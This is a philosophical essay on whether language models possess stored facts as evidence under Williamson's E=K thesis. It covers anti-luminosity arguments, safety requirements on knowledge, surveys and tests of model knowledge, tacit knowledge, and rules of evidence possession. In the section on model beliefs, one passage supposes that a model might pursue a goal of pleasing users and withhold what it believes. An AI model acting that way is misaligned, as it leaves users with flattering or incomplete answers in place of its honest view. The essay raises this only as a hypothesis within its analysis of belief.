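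The second premise rests partly on people's limited ability to notice small differences. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, describes a long row of rods arranged by length. Nobody can tell a rod from its neighbours by eye, though anyone can tell the first from the last. Likewise, the woman's feeling changes too little from one moment of the morning to the next for her to notice, so her confidence changes only slightly.

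The premise also relies on a safety requirement, under which an agent knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. Someone who decides out of pessimism that her lottery ticket will lose does not know that it will, even if she is right, because the balls could easily have fallen differently.

Suppose the woman feels cold up to moment 19 but not from moment 20.

| Moment | Her confidence that she feels cold | Does she feel cold? | Does the second premise allow her to know it? |
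|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| 18 | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
| 19 | 0.81 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 0.80 | No | No |
| 99 | 0.01 | No | No |

At moment 20 she no longer feels cold but is still 0.80 confident that she does. Williamson concludes that her confidence of 0.81 at moment 19 is not reliable enough for knowledge. At moment 19 she therefore feels cold without being in a position to know it.

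The argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, which seems to show that removing grains one at a time can never turn a heap into something else. But the second premise can't produce a paradox by itself, because it starts from knowledge and ends with a feeling. We can apply it again only if we assume luminosity, which takes us from the feeling back to knowledge. In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson (2004) replies that we may have no reason to accept a premise even if it avoids paradox.

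An argument of the same form applies to almost any condition that can fade gradually, including having a fact as evidence. Suppose someone learns a neighbour's name and slowly forgets it over ten years. Her memory is never noticeably different from the day before. On the last day she knows the name, she is not in a position to know that she knows it. On E=K, the name is still part of her evidence, but she can't tell that it is. So if the argument works, not even humans are guaranteed access to their own evidence. Limiting evidence to feelings would not restore the guarantee, because the earlier example of the woman's morning was about a feeling.

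### Guidance and reasonable mistakes

People want evidence to guide what they believe, but an agent who can't tell what her evidence is may not be able to tell what it supports. Williamson replies that this is a problem for every theory of evidence. He finds his own inner life harder to assess than his physical surroundings, so he doubts that evidence about one's own mind would be a better guide.

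Thomas Kelly objects to E=K with the case of a thinker whom a demon deceives into seeming to see blood on a knife, and who believes that there is blood on it. She may never have considered the weaker claim that there appears to be blood, so she may know nothing that supports her belief. On E=K she then has no evidence for it, yet it seems more reasonable than a belief she adopted on a whim. Williamson accepts that she has no evidence. He says that her belief seems reasonable, and that we don't criticise her for it, because it comes from a good disposition, the same one that gives people knowledge when they see real blood. Internalists will still think that her experience gives her a reason for this particular belief, and a good general disposition is not a reason.

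### Could the belief fade with the feeling?

Berker objects that safety, in its most plausible form, rules out only false beliefs in similar cases. Suppose the woman counts as believing that she feels cold when her confidence is above 0.8. At moment 20 her confidence is exactly 0.8, so she no longer believes it. She never has a false belief, and her belief at moment 19 seems safe. To defend the second premise, Williamson has to treat her remaining confidence as an error even though it falls short of belief.

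Berker argues that this standard is too strict. He invents a unit of felt cold, the freezon, and imagines someone whose feeling in freezons is always 50 less than 100 times her confidence that she feels cold. She has 31 freezons at moment 19 and 30 at moment 20. If people feel cold only above 30 freezons, then at moment 20 she stops both feeling cold and believing that she feels cold. It is hard to see what would make her more reliable, except a sudden drop in confidence at exactly that point. Yet we would rely on a warning light that turned red above a certain temperature, even if its colour changed gradually around that point.

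If the feeling and the belief ended together by coincidence, the belief might still fall short of knowledge. Berker accepts that Williamson's argument works for beliefs about the temperature outdoors, because a perfect match there would be luck. A match between feeling cold and believing that one feels cold would not be luck if the two were constitutively connected, meaning that part of what it is to have the belief, on careful reflection, is to have the feeling. Defenders of luminosity usually think there is such a connection. Berker objects that the argument assumes there isn't, though he does not establish that there is.

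Weatherson describes how a mind might have this connection. When his character Mr Davis feels cold, the same brain state is both his feeling and his belief that he feels cold. The belief ends when the feeling does, so it can't be false. Weatherson calls a belief safe if it would be true in similar cases, even if its content were different, so this belief is safe. He supports this definition with the example of Mr Davis guessing that 193 plus 245 is 438. The guess is unsafe because he might easily have guessed 338, even though what he believes could not have been false.

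Mr Davis can form a separate judgement about his feeling by a kind of inner perception, and Weatherson allows that Williamson's argument may succeed against that judgement. Weatherson also thinks the question of whether anyone's mind works like Mr Davis's is wide open and partly empirical. So his reply and Berker's show that some conditions might be luminous, but an internalist needs more than that to guarantee access to evidence.

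### Access that an agent cannot use

Smithies is not persuaded by these replies. He grants for the sake of argument that Williamson is right about what agents are able to know, but distinguishes this from what they have grounds to know. Suppose someone sees the shade red-48, and her experience represents it as exactly that shade. When she sees shades one after another, she can't tell red-48 from red-47 or red-49. Smithies thinks she has justification to believe that her experience represents red-48, but lacks the capacity to form a justified belief on that basis.

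The woman who is warming up could be in a similar position. She responds alike to moments 19 and 20, but on Smithies's view her evidence differs sharply between them, because she feels cold at moment 19 and doesn't at moment 20. Her limited ability to tell the moments apart restricts what she can do with her evidence, but not what evidence she has. If this is right, feeling cold can still be luminous in the sense that whenever she feels cold, she has the grounds to know that she does.

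This defence preserves the guarantee but makes it less useful. Many people want evidence to be accessible so that agents can follow it, and an agent can't follow evidence she can't respond to. The defence also gives internalists less reason to deny that agents have evidence they can't use, though Smithies can still say that justification comes from conscious states.

Berker instead falls back on the claim that people who feel cold might always be in a position to believe it justifiably, even if they can't always know it. A justified belief can be false, so it doesn't need to be safe from error. Smithies thinks this fails if people who don't feel cold must also be able to believe justifiably that they don't. He argues that the fact that justifies the belief would then be the fact it is about, and the belief would need a margin for error after all.

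### The price of denying access

Externalists have a problem of their own with beliefs such as "P, but I shouldn't believe P", which philosophers call epistemically akratic. In Salow's example, an agent knows that she is looking at either a red wall or a white wall in red light. The fact that it looks red supports its being red to degree 0.9. If the wall is red, an externalist can say that she sees this and has it as evidence, so her evidence supports it to degree 1. Suppose that the wall is in fact white. Her evidence then supports its being red to degree 0.9, but her best estimate of how strongly her evidence supports this is

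(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 1) = 0.99

If she follows her evidence, she will be 0.9 confident that the wall is red while estimating that her evidence supports 0.99.

The same numbers create a problem even before she looks. Suppose she already knows that the wall will look red whether or not it is red, and is 0.9 confident that it is. She can then expect her evidence after looking to support the wall's being red to degree 0.99, on average. If she wanted to believe that the wall was red, she could expect to gain support for that belief just by looking. Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that this kind of intentionally biased inquiry is impossible, and that its impossibility strongly supports a principle of access to one's evidence.

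In *Elusive Externalism*, however, Salow rejects negative access and tries to avoid akratic beliefs in another way. He proposes that what an agent means by "evidence" depends on which possibilities she takes seriously. If she takes the possibility of red light seriously, she uses a strict standard on which the wall's being red can't be part of her evidence until she has checked the lighting. She knows that she hasn't checked, so she estimates the support at 0.9. If she ignores that possibility, she believes that the wall is red and that her evidence includes this. Either way, her confidence matches her estimate. Negative access still fails in some cases on this view, but a fully coherent agent never suspects that it fails in her own.

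Internalists might say that an agent who starts to consider the red light has found out by reflection what her evidence is. Salow replies that reflection has only replaced her question with an easier one. He compares it to an app that is advertised as putting you in a position to know your bank balance, and does so by giving all your money to charity.

### Does the argument apply to a network?

The argument from fading conditions needs a condition that can end gradually and an agent whose confidence does not change sharply when it ends. Researchers could look for both in a language model. Suppose they fine-tune a model in tiny steps until it no longer stores the fact about Oasis, and keep 99 copies from along the way. They ask each copy whether it has the fact, and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.99 to 0.01 in steps of 0.01. If copy 19 is the last to store the fact, its probability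 of answering "yes" is 0.81, and the probability for copy 20, which no longer stores the fact, is 0.80. If we treat these probabilities as confidence, copy 19's report is accurate, but the second premise implies that it is not safe enough to be knowledge.

Safety is a requirement on knowledge, so this example assumes that a model can know things. If it can't, the argument is unnecessary, because the model is then never in a position to know what it stores.

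We also can't assume that a model has limited powers of discrimination just because it is finite. An ordinary computer program can read a number from its memory and print it exactly. If a network had a similar routine for reading its stored values, its reports could change from "yes" to "no" at exactly the right step. But training does not ordinarily give a language model a routine for inspecting its weights, and in the experiments on introspection, the models' reports were often unreliable. It is therefore reasonable to assume that current models have limited powers of discrimination, but this need not be true of every network.

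Berker's and Weatherson's replies would apply if a model's report of a state were constitutively linked to that state. A high correlation between them would not establish this link, because an outside observer's reports could also correlate with the state. Researchers would have to try to separate the state from the report. They could change the state in small steps and check whether the report changed at the same point. They could then look for an alteration that removed the state but left the report, or removed the report's basis but left the state. If the same components realised the state and the report's basis, researchers should find no such alteration.

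Existing results offer little support for a link this close. When Tang and colleagues replaced the values of single neurons, the model's reports often did not change to match. Even in models that reported accurately, Atkinson and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.34 between choosing and reporting, which is far from identity.

A link like Mr Davis's is most plausible for facts that a model has already retrieved. The activations that make "Oasis" the likely answer might also make the model report that it knows the answer. It is hard to see how such a link could exist for a fact that a question fails to retrieve. The report depends on the activations, and if the stored fact doesn't affect them, removing it from the weights would leave the report unchanged. So even if Berker and Weatherson are right about feelings, their replies give no reason to think that a model can always detect an unretrieved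 fact in its weights.

### Imperfect access and no access

This argument doesn't show that information an agent can never reach is part of its evidence. With the numbers above, access fails at only one of the 19 moments when the woman feels cold, and as Weatherson notes, the failures are always borderline cases. So an internalist could accept the argument and require only that evidence be accessible in cases that aren't borderline. If a model firmly stores the fact about Oasis but can't produce it however long it thinks about the club, the case isn't borderline, and this weaker requirement would still exclude the fact from the model's evidence.

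The argument is also about reflective access. An internalist who requires only that the fact itself can come to mind doesn't need to assume luminosity. On the last day the woman knows her neighbour's name, she can still produce it, although she can't tell whether she knows it or is guessing. The name is accessible to her by this weaker standard, but a fact that the model couldn't retrieve with any amount of thinking would still be inaccessible to it.

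Being inside an agent doesn't make information evidence either. Williamson points out that we usually don't know the microphysical states of our own brains and can learn about them only through difficult research, and he gives them no special standing as evidence. The numbers in a network's weights are in much the same position. On E=K, a fact encoded in the weights is part of the model's evidence only if the model knows it, and the argument about fading conditions does not show that the model knows such facts.

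## Does a model know the facts its weights encode?

A library stores thousands of facts about rock music without knowing any of them, and a language model might do the same. On most accounts, knowing something requires believing it. Williamson doesn't define knowledge in terms of belief, but he holds that knowing is itself a mental state. He also accepts the safety requirement. Under E=K, then, the fact about Oasis is part of a model's evidence only if the model is in the right kind of mental state and could not easily have been wrong.

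### What a wrong answer shows about belief

Suppose a model always answers "the Boardwalk" when users ask where Oasis first played, but always names another band when they ask who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. The model may still believe that Oasis first played there, since people often fail to think of things they believe. The wrong answer doesn't contradict that belief, because two bands could have played their first gigs at the same club, so the model may have a true belief about Oasis and a false one about the other band.

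If beliefs are dispositions to answer and act in certain ways, the model's answers about where Oasis played show at least part of the right disposition. The model might include the Boardwalk in a tour of places connected with Oasis but leave Oasis out of the text for a plaque on the Boardwalk's wall. Philosophers who think a belief must guide behaviour wherever it is relevant will deny that the model believes Oasis played there. Those who allow for lapses can say that it does, though this is harder to defend if the model leaves Oasis out every time.

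It is harder to attribute a belief to a model that fails in both directions and reproduces the fact only when it reads the passage it probably learned the fact from. Similarly, someone who can sing a line in a foreign language only after hearing the previous line may not believe the words, or even understand them.

### Right answers that could easily have been wrong

Suppose a model answers the question about the club eight times, naming Oasis five times and other bands three times. Even if it believes its answer each time it says "Oasis", the answer doesn't seem to be knowledge, because the model could easily have said something else.

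Some of this variation may come from the software that picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. If the software always picked the most probable word, the model might say "Oasis" every time. The answer would still be unsafe if a slightly different question made another band more probable, so researchers testing for safety should vary the question as well as repeat it.

Consistent answers can also be unsafe. A model might learn where Oasis first played from a single fan site whose owner had guessed the venue correctly. It might then answer correctly every time, however the question was worded, but it could easily have learned a falsehood instead. If the model had learned the fact from several good sources, its answers would be much safer, even if they were no more consistent.

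Whether an answer is safe also depends on which cases count as similar. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time when users give the band and ask for the venue, but only 20% of the time when they give the venue and ask for the band. Its answer about Oasis looks safe if only questions that give the band count as similar, but unsafe if all questions about first gigs count, since the model is right about 60% of the time when users ask both kinds equally often. Reliabilists face the same choice when deciding which process produced a belief, and call this the generality problem.

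The narrower grouping seems better here. A woman who sees well only close up knows the title of the book in her hand, although she would misread a distant road sign. Similarly, the model's errors about clubs need not undermine its answers about bands. So a model that never names Oasis when a user asks about the club may fail to believe the fact, but its errors don't make its answer about the band unsafe. If it sometimes names Oasis and sometimes another band, it may believe the fact unsafely. If it does no better when a user asks about the band, it probably meets neither the belief requirement nor the safety requirement.

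### Five definitions of knowledge for models

Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical accounts of knowledge into definitions for language models. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with informal versions of the accounts. In the table, ratings of 1 or 2 count as disagreement and ratings of 4 or 5 as agreement.

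| Account, and the philosopher they cite for it | What a model needs in order to know p | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | p is true, and the model believes p and everything that follows from it, and nothing that implies p is false | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | p is true, and the model believes p and has some justification for it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
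| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct prediction (Austin) | The model probably has true beliefs about p and the relevant things that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

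Fierro and colleagues tested some of these definitions on a small Llama model, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers included that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs and that mammals don't lay eggs. On the true-belief definition, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, because its other answers imply that they aren't. It does know this on the justified-belief definition, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals, and on the prediction definition, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is true in most cases.

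The true-belief definition is too demanding. Nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe, so on this definition people would know very little. Many people also know that platypuses are mammals but would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they normally don't.

Under these definitions, a model believes p if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives. Take the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk. The model's confidence is high when the alternatives are other venues for Oasis's first gig, but low when they are other bands that might have started at the Boardwalk. The definitions don't specify which comparison matters, so they don't settle whether the model believes the fact.

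Fierro and colleagues' test for justification can be met in an internalist way, by sound reasoning from the model, or in an externalist way, by training text to which researchers can trace the belief. If researchers found a page that plainly states where Oasis first played, the model could have a justification that it was unable to cite. The virtue definition is harder to test, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to aim at the truth. Fierro and colleagues suggest using a probe to see whether the model distinguishes reliable training text from unreliable text, which would at least be relevant to the case of the fan site.

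The survey also asked whether language models know anything now. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Asked whether models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes. The survey dates from 2024 and recruited volunteers through mailing lists, so these figures are only a rough guide to either profession. Philosophers may also have had a low opinion of the true-belief account partly because the survey's description of it left out the demanding condition about what follows from a belief.

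### Is the knowledge bank Williamson's view?

Williamson holds, as Fierro and colleagues report, that we can't analyse knowledge as belief plus justification or anything else. He takes knowledge as basic and uses it to explain belief. From this, Fierro and colleagues derive the definition that a model knows p if and only if p is in its knowledge bank. They consider reading this to mean that a model knows whatever it outputs, but recommend against using the definition because it wouldn't distinguish knowledge from belief. They also consider that a separate component might hold what a model knows, but they don't know of anyone who has identified one.

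The definition leaves out the requirement of truth. In an appendix, Fierro and colleagues state the usual principle that whatever is known is true:

□p → p

They say that this would not apply to their version of Williamson's view, on which the truth of p is relative to the agent. That can't be the notion of knowledge in E=K, which implies that all evidence is true. Williamson's zoo visitor doesn't know that he has seen a zebra, however firmly he believes it.

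The mistake may come from assuming that a concept we can't define has no necessary conditions. Everything red is coloured, even if nobody can define "red" as "coloured" plus some further condition. Similarly, Williamson can say that knowledge requires truth and safety without claiming that these are enough for knowledge. So the fact that 84% of philosophers reject the knowledge-bank account is not good evidence that they reject Williamson's. A fairer test of whether a model knows p would check whether p is true, whether the model could easily have been wrong about p, and whether it has the kind of mental state that could be knowledge.

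### Tests based on recall

Much of the research that Fierro and colleagues review uses a simpler test, in which a model knows a fact if it correctly completes one sentence stating it, such as "The capital of Germany is". By this standard, the model in our example knows that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. It doesn't know this under Calderon and colleagues' rule, because it fails the questions that start from the club.

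Calderon and colleagues are right that a model doesn't know a fact just because it can reproduce it in the original passage. Combined with E=K, their rule would exclude from the model's evidence any encoded facts it cannot recall. But the rule also requires the model to succeed in both directions, which seems too strict for knowledge. A taxi driver who can always name the street a hotel is on knows that it is on that street, even if she can't recall the hotel when a passenger names only the street.

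The rule is too lenient in another respect. A model that gave five correct and three incorrect answers to each question would still count as knowing the fact. A person who got the answer wrong that often wouldn't have safe beliefs about it. The rule is a reasonable measure of recall, but E=K needs a different account of knowledge.

### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, an idea she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. Tacit knowledge lies between having a rule written down and merely behaving in accordance with it. Some older AI systems have explicit knowledge, because they look up statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs may behave as though it used a rule about pointed ears, but it might behave the same way if it used pupil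 shape instead. To have tacit knowledge of a rule, a system needs an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour.

Davies set three conditions for this. First, the system's inputs and outputs must represent something, as sentences do. Second, the system must be causally systematic, which means a common mechanism must produce all the answers that depend on the same fact. For example, one mechanism might produce "Paris" in response to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. A network that had memorised each question separately would give the same answers without such a mechanism. Third, questions with the same meaning must share a property that engages the mechanism.

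Davies thought neural networks of this kind couldn't meet the third condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no identical property. Budding replies that the property doesn't have to be identical. Language models represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, and she thinks this similarity is enough to send related questions through the same mechanism.

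Her main evidence that some models are causally systematic comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to certain components in the middle layers. They then altered weights in one of these components to change a fact, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The changes usually carried over to differently worded questions about the same fact and left most unrelated answers unchanged. In a network that had memorised every question separately, changing one answer would not have affected the paraphrases.

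Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and some affected unrelated answers. When Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the work, they found that editing elsewhere worked about as well as editing where the tracing had located the fact. The experiments therefore support the existence of a common mechanism more strongly than any claim about its location.

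Meng and colleagues suggest that these components work roughly like a lookup table, in which a subject brings up its properties, such as the Space Needle's location. If a model stores the fact about Oasis this way, the band's name would bring up the Boardwalk, but the club's name might not bring up the band. The model could then have tacit knowledge that produces its answers about Oasis but not its answers about the club. Researchers could test this by editing the model to give Oasis a different first venue, then asking it multiple-choice questions that start from the Boardwalk. If those answers also changed, the same mechanism would probably produce both sets of answers.

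Tacit knowledge in this sense isn't enough for evidence under E=K, because it doesn't have to be true. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may meet Davies's conditions as well as it did before the edit, but nobody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

Even true tacit knowledge may not be evidence. A linguist presumably has tacit knowledge of the grammar of her own language, but she can't use it to refute a colleague's theory of that grammar until she has considered some sentences and noticed which ones sound wrong. If the rules were already part of her evidence, she could rule out every false theory without considering any sentences. Budding mentions similar reasons for doubting that tacit knowledge is really knowledge: people are often unaware of it, may lack the concepts to state it, and use it for a narrower range of purposes than their beliefs. She leaves that question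 open and focuses on how tacit knowledge explains behaviour.

A model can state the fact about Oasis when a user asks about the band, so the fact differs from a rule of grammar. Tacit knowledge may also help the model meet the safety requirement. If one mechanism produces "the Boardwalk" however a user words the question, a small change in wording is unlikely to lead to an error. A model that had memorised the answer to only one wording would lack this protection.

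### A separate concept for language models

Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul (2024) propose that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which a model gains by learning to generate the next word. They distinguish this from the worldly knowledge that people have, and ask how far instrumental knowledge incorporates models of the world that could connect it to worldly knowledge.

A model can get better at predicting text by learning popular misconceptions as well as facts. Instrumental knowledge would therefore count as evidence under E=K only if it were true and safe as well as useful for prediction. It would be a better candidate if the model could also reason with it, for example by using what it had learned about Oasis's early career to reject a claim that the band began in London.

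In Fierro and colleagues' survey, 44% of computer scientists and 33% of philosophers said that knowledge should have a different definition for non-humans. But Williamson's arguments for E=K are about knowledge in the ordinary sense. Anyone who uses a different definition has to show that knowledge in that sense can still rule out hypotheses and support explanations.

### Do models have beliefs?

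In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein approach this question by asking whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes on its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered the activations that seemed to represent a square, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, so the network was using the information the probes had found.

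Beliefs also have to guide action. According to interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein see some evidence that models meet this standard in how they play games of cooperation, and in coding agents that make plans, run tests and revise their work. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor instead require an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. On either view, it is hard to attribute stable beliefs to a model if small changes to a prompt greatly alter what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and conclude that the evidence is inconclusive. They contrast their approach with that of Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who infer that models have beliefs directly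 from their ability to answer questions and make suggestions.

The model's different answers about Oasis and the Boardwalk are an example of this instability. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two responses to the general problem. One is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. If so, the agent in a conversation about Oasis might know where the band first played, while the agent in a conversation about the club does not, even though both use the same weights. The other is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. That might explain why a model withholds a fact, but it doesn't explain why a model would name the wrong band in reply to a harmless question about a club.

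Grace Helton's theory of belief creates a more specific problem for stored facts. She argues that people believe something only if they ought to change their minds when given strong evidence against it, and that they ought to do so only if they can. Nothing a user tells a model can change what its weights store. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's activations do respond to new evidence. They suggest that a model could have occurrent beliefs, which are active in its current computation, even if the representations in its weights aren't beliefs. The fact about Oasis could then become a belief when the model retrieved it. If knowledge requires belief, E=K would exclude from the model's evidence every fact it had not retrieved.

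It seems too strict to say that a system has beliefs only if it can retain corrections to them. Someone with severe amnesia may accept a correction, forget it a few minutes later and return to what she learned as a child, but it would be odd to conclude that she has no lasting beliefs on the subject. A model that accepts a correction for the rest of a conversation is in a similar position, because it responds to evidence even though it can't retain the change.

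### Are models epistemic agents?

*Epistemological Fault Lines* (December 2025) presents a broader objection, that language models are not epistemic agents. It describes them as systems that complete patterns in text without forming beliefs about the world. If this is right, a model has no evidence under E=K, however reliably it retrieves facts. On Smithies's view, a model that is not conscious also has no evidence.

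Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the related argument that models are only "stochastic parrots" because they are trained to predict words. Representing the world may be a good way to predict words. For instance, a model would predict the next line of a physics textbook more easily if it represented some physics. A system's training objective therefore doesn't settle whether it represents the world, though representing the world isn't sufficient for belief.

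A July 2026 reply argues that criticism of treating models as epistemic agents assumes internalism. This is a good objection to the complaint that a model can't monitor its own judgement, because externalists deny that a knower must be able to. It is a weaker objection to the claim that models have no beliefs, because E=K, the thesis that a subject's evidence is what it knows, still requires a knower.

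Hila takes a position between these, claiming that models meet reliabilist standards but not reflective ones. This is plausible for a model that nearly always gives the right location for a band's first gig. But the process that answers questions about clubs may be very unreliable, so a model can meet reliabilist standards for one kind of question and fail them for another. A model could also be reliable without knowing anything, as a thermometer is, and according to E=K it would then have no evidence.

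### When E=K counts a stored fact as evidence

If models have no mental states, then under E=K no stored fact is part of their evidence. The table assumes instead that models can have beliefs, that a belief can be a lasting disposition, and that nothing else prevents a safe, true belief from being knowledge.

| What the model does | Does it believe the fact? | Is the belief safe? | Is the fact evidence under E=K? |
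|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly in both directions, however users word the question | Yes | Yes, if it learned the fact from good sources | Yes, if the belief is safe |
| Always names the club when given the band, but never the band when given the club | Probably | Yes, if its sources were good and its errors about clubs don't count as similar cases | Yes, if it has the belief and the belief is safe |
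| Names the club in five of eight attempts when given the band, and never the band when given the club | Perhaps | No | No |
| Completes the original passage but can't answer questions about the fact | Doubtful | It may have no belief to assess | Probably not |

The model in our running example fits the second row. If it knows that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, that fact is part of its evidence under E=K, even while a user is asking about the club and the model is naming the wrong band. People still know a fact when a question fails to bring it to mind. If only retrieved facts could be beliefs, or if each conversation involved a separate agent, the fact would be part of the model's evidence when a user asked about Oasis but not when a user asked only about the club.

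## How easily must a stored fact come to mind to count as possessed?

On E=K, an agent can have a fact as evidence even when a question fails to bring it to mind. Philosophers who reject E=K may agree, but they need another way to say which unrecalled facts an agent possesses. Perrine (2018), in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*, discusses three rules:

- Richard Feldman's narrow rule: an agent's evidence at a time is whatever the agent is thinking of or experiencing at that time.
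- The wide rule: an agent's evidence at a time is all the information the agent has stored at that time.
- Kevin McCain's moderate rule: an agent has p as evidence about q if and only if the agent is aware of p, or is disposed to think of p on considering whether q is true.

The narrow and wide rules each give an agent a single body of evidence, but under the moderate rule, an agent's evidence depends on the claim it is considering. Suppose a user asks a model whether the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk was known for its two brothers. The model stores the fact that Oasis played their first gig there, but this question fails to retrieve it. The fact is part of the model's evidence under the wide rule but not under the narrow one. If this question regularly fails to retrieve the fact, the moderate rule excludes it too. But the model might easily retrieve the same fact when considering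 whether Oasis played their first gig in Manchester, because that claim includes the band's name. Under the moderate rule, the model would then have the fact as evidence about Manchester but not about the brothers.

### What a sleeper knows

Perrine criticizes evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if it fits the agent's evidence. Evidentialists usually add that knowledge requires justification, so on their view anyone who knows something has evidence for it. A woman in a dreamless sleep still knows that she has a brother and that she is over 18. Under the narrow rule she has no evidence for either, because she isn't thinking of anything. An evidentialist who accepts the narrow rule must therefore say that she stops knowing these things when she falls asleep.

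Feldman could reply that "know" has two senses, and that the sleeper knows these things dispositionally. Perrine sees no independent reason to believe in a second sense, since learning what people were thinking of doesn't usually change our minds about what they knew. He thinks the reply fails even if there is a second sense, because either dispositional knowledge isn't real knowledge and the sleeper still doesn't know that she has a brother, or it is and she has knowledge without justification, which evidentialists deny. According to Perrine, Feldman seems most inclined to accept the moderately sceptical result.

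A model answering a question about tax law is like someone whose mind is on other things. Under the narrow rule, it has no evidence about Oasis, however well it would answer a question about them. Between requests, a model is a more extreme case than a sleeper, because it isn't computing anything. But the sleeper seems to keep her knowledge partly because she will wake up as the same person. If each conversation involves a different agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest it might, no agent exists between requests to have evidence.

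### A memory that therapy might recover

McCain rejects the wide rule because of a case like this one. Sara, in her thirties, has a deeply buried memory that it rained on the third of March when she was three. Only years of training and therapy would bring it to mind, and she hasn't had any. If everything she stored were evidence, she would be justified in believing that it rained that day, which McCain finds implausible.

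A defender of the wide rule could answer that Sara has justification she can't use. Smithies similarly holds that agents can have justification for beliefs they lack the capacity to form properly. But if Sara now guessed that it had been dry that day, the defender would have to say that her guess went against her evidence, and it is hard to see what she should have done differently.

Some of Sara's other childhood memories come to mind easily, and some need a specific kind of prompt. Stored facts in a model vary in the same way. A plain question retrieves some, and a specific prompt, such as the original Wikipedia passage, can bring out others. The closest equivalent to Sara's therapy is further training, such as the reinforcement learning in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. If a model needs such training before it can recall a fact, McCain's verdict on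 Sara suggests it doesn't yet possess that fact.

### Able to recall but not disposed to

Perrine imagines Ray, a racist and leading researcher on child development whose own studies conclusively show that children of a certain race acquire some skills later than other children. Ray remembers these studies and can summarise them on request, but when he considers why he holds this view, he almost always thinks of his prejudices instead. Under McCain's rule, the studies are not part of his evidence for their own conclusions. Perrine finds this very counterintuitive, since a court could reasonably call Ray as an expert witness because of the studies. Ray's belief may be unjustified because it rests on prejudice, but that doesn't mean he lacks the evidence.

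The obvious fix is to require an ability instead of a disposition, so that an agent has p as evidence about q if it can reflect on q and bring p to mind while doing so.

Models can also have the ability to recall something without being disposed to. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access* tested reasoning models on trivia questions with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. By default, the models did not do their best thinking for recall. A model that recalls a fact only when given that instruction is like Ray, who needs someone to ask about his studies.

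For some models, thinking strengthens the ability to answer correctly but weakens the disposition to do so. Calderon and colleagues found that prompting three of the Gemma models to reason step by step made them more likely to give at least one right answer but less likely to be right consistently. Thinking would therefore add to these models' evidence under the ability version of the rule, but could reduce it under McCain's own version. One right answer in eight could be a lucky guess, so the ability version also needs a way to exclude guesses.

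### Hal, who cannot reflect

Perrine argues that the ability version is too intellectual, using the example of Hal, whose disabilities leave him with a very short attention span and unable to follow a train of thought. Hal has often visited his sister Monique in Nashville, and whenever someone asks where she lives, he remembers the visits and answers correctly. Right now he is thinking about something else. Since he can't reflect on where she lives, the ability version implies that his memories of the visits aren't part of his evidence. An evidentialist would then have to say that he doesn't know where she lives, but he plainly does.

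Perrine therefore considers a weaker version, on which an agent has p as evidence about q if it is aware of p, or could bring p to mind if something directed its attention to q. Someone else's question can direct Hal's attention, so he has his evidence. Ray also has his, because he could think of his studies if his attention were on their conclusions. Sara still lacks hers, because directing her attention to that day in March would not bring the memory back.

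Of these people, Hal is most like a system without reflective access. Both Hal and a language model can answer reliably when asked about the matter, and a model ordinarily computes nothing until someone gives it text. If Hal has evidence, being unable to start reflecting doesn't by itself prevent a model from having evidence.

But Hal and the model have different limitations. A model that thinks before answering can follow a much longer train of thought than Hal can, but it may lack the ability to tell which facts it stores. Nothing in the story suggests that Hal lacks this ability. If someone asked whether he knew where his sister lived, he could presumably say yes correctly, because he remembered her house.

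Hal also remembers his visits, which support his answer, whereas a model asked where Oasis first played may retrieve "the Boardwalk" and nothing that supports it. Perrine can assume that Hal has beliefs, but whether a model has beliefs is controversial.

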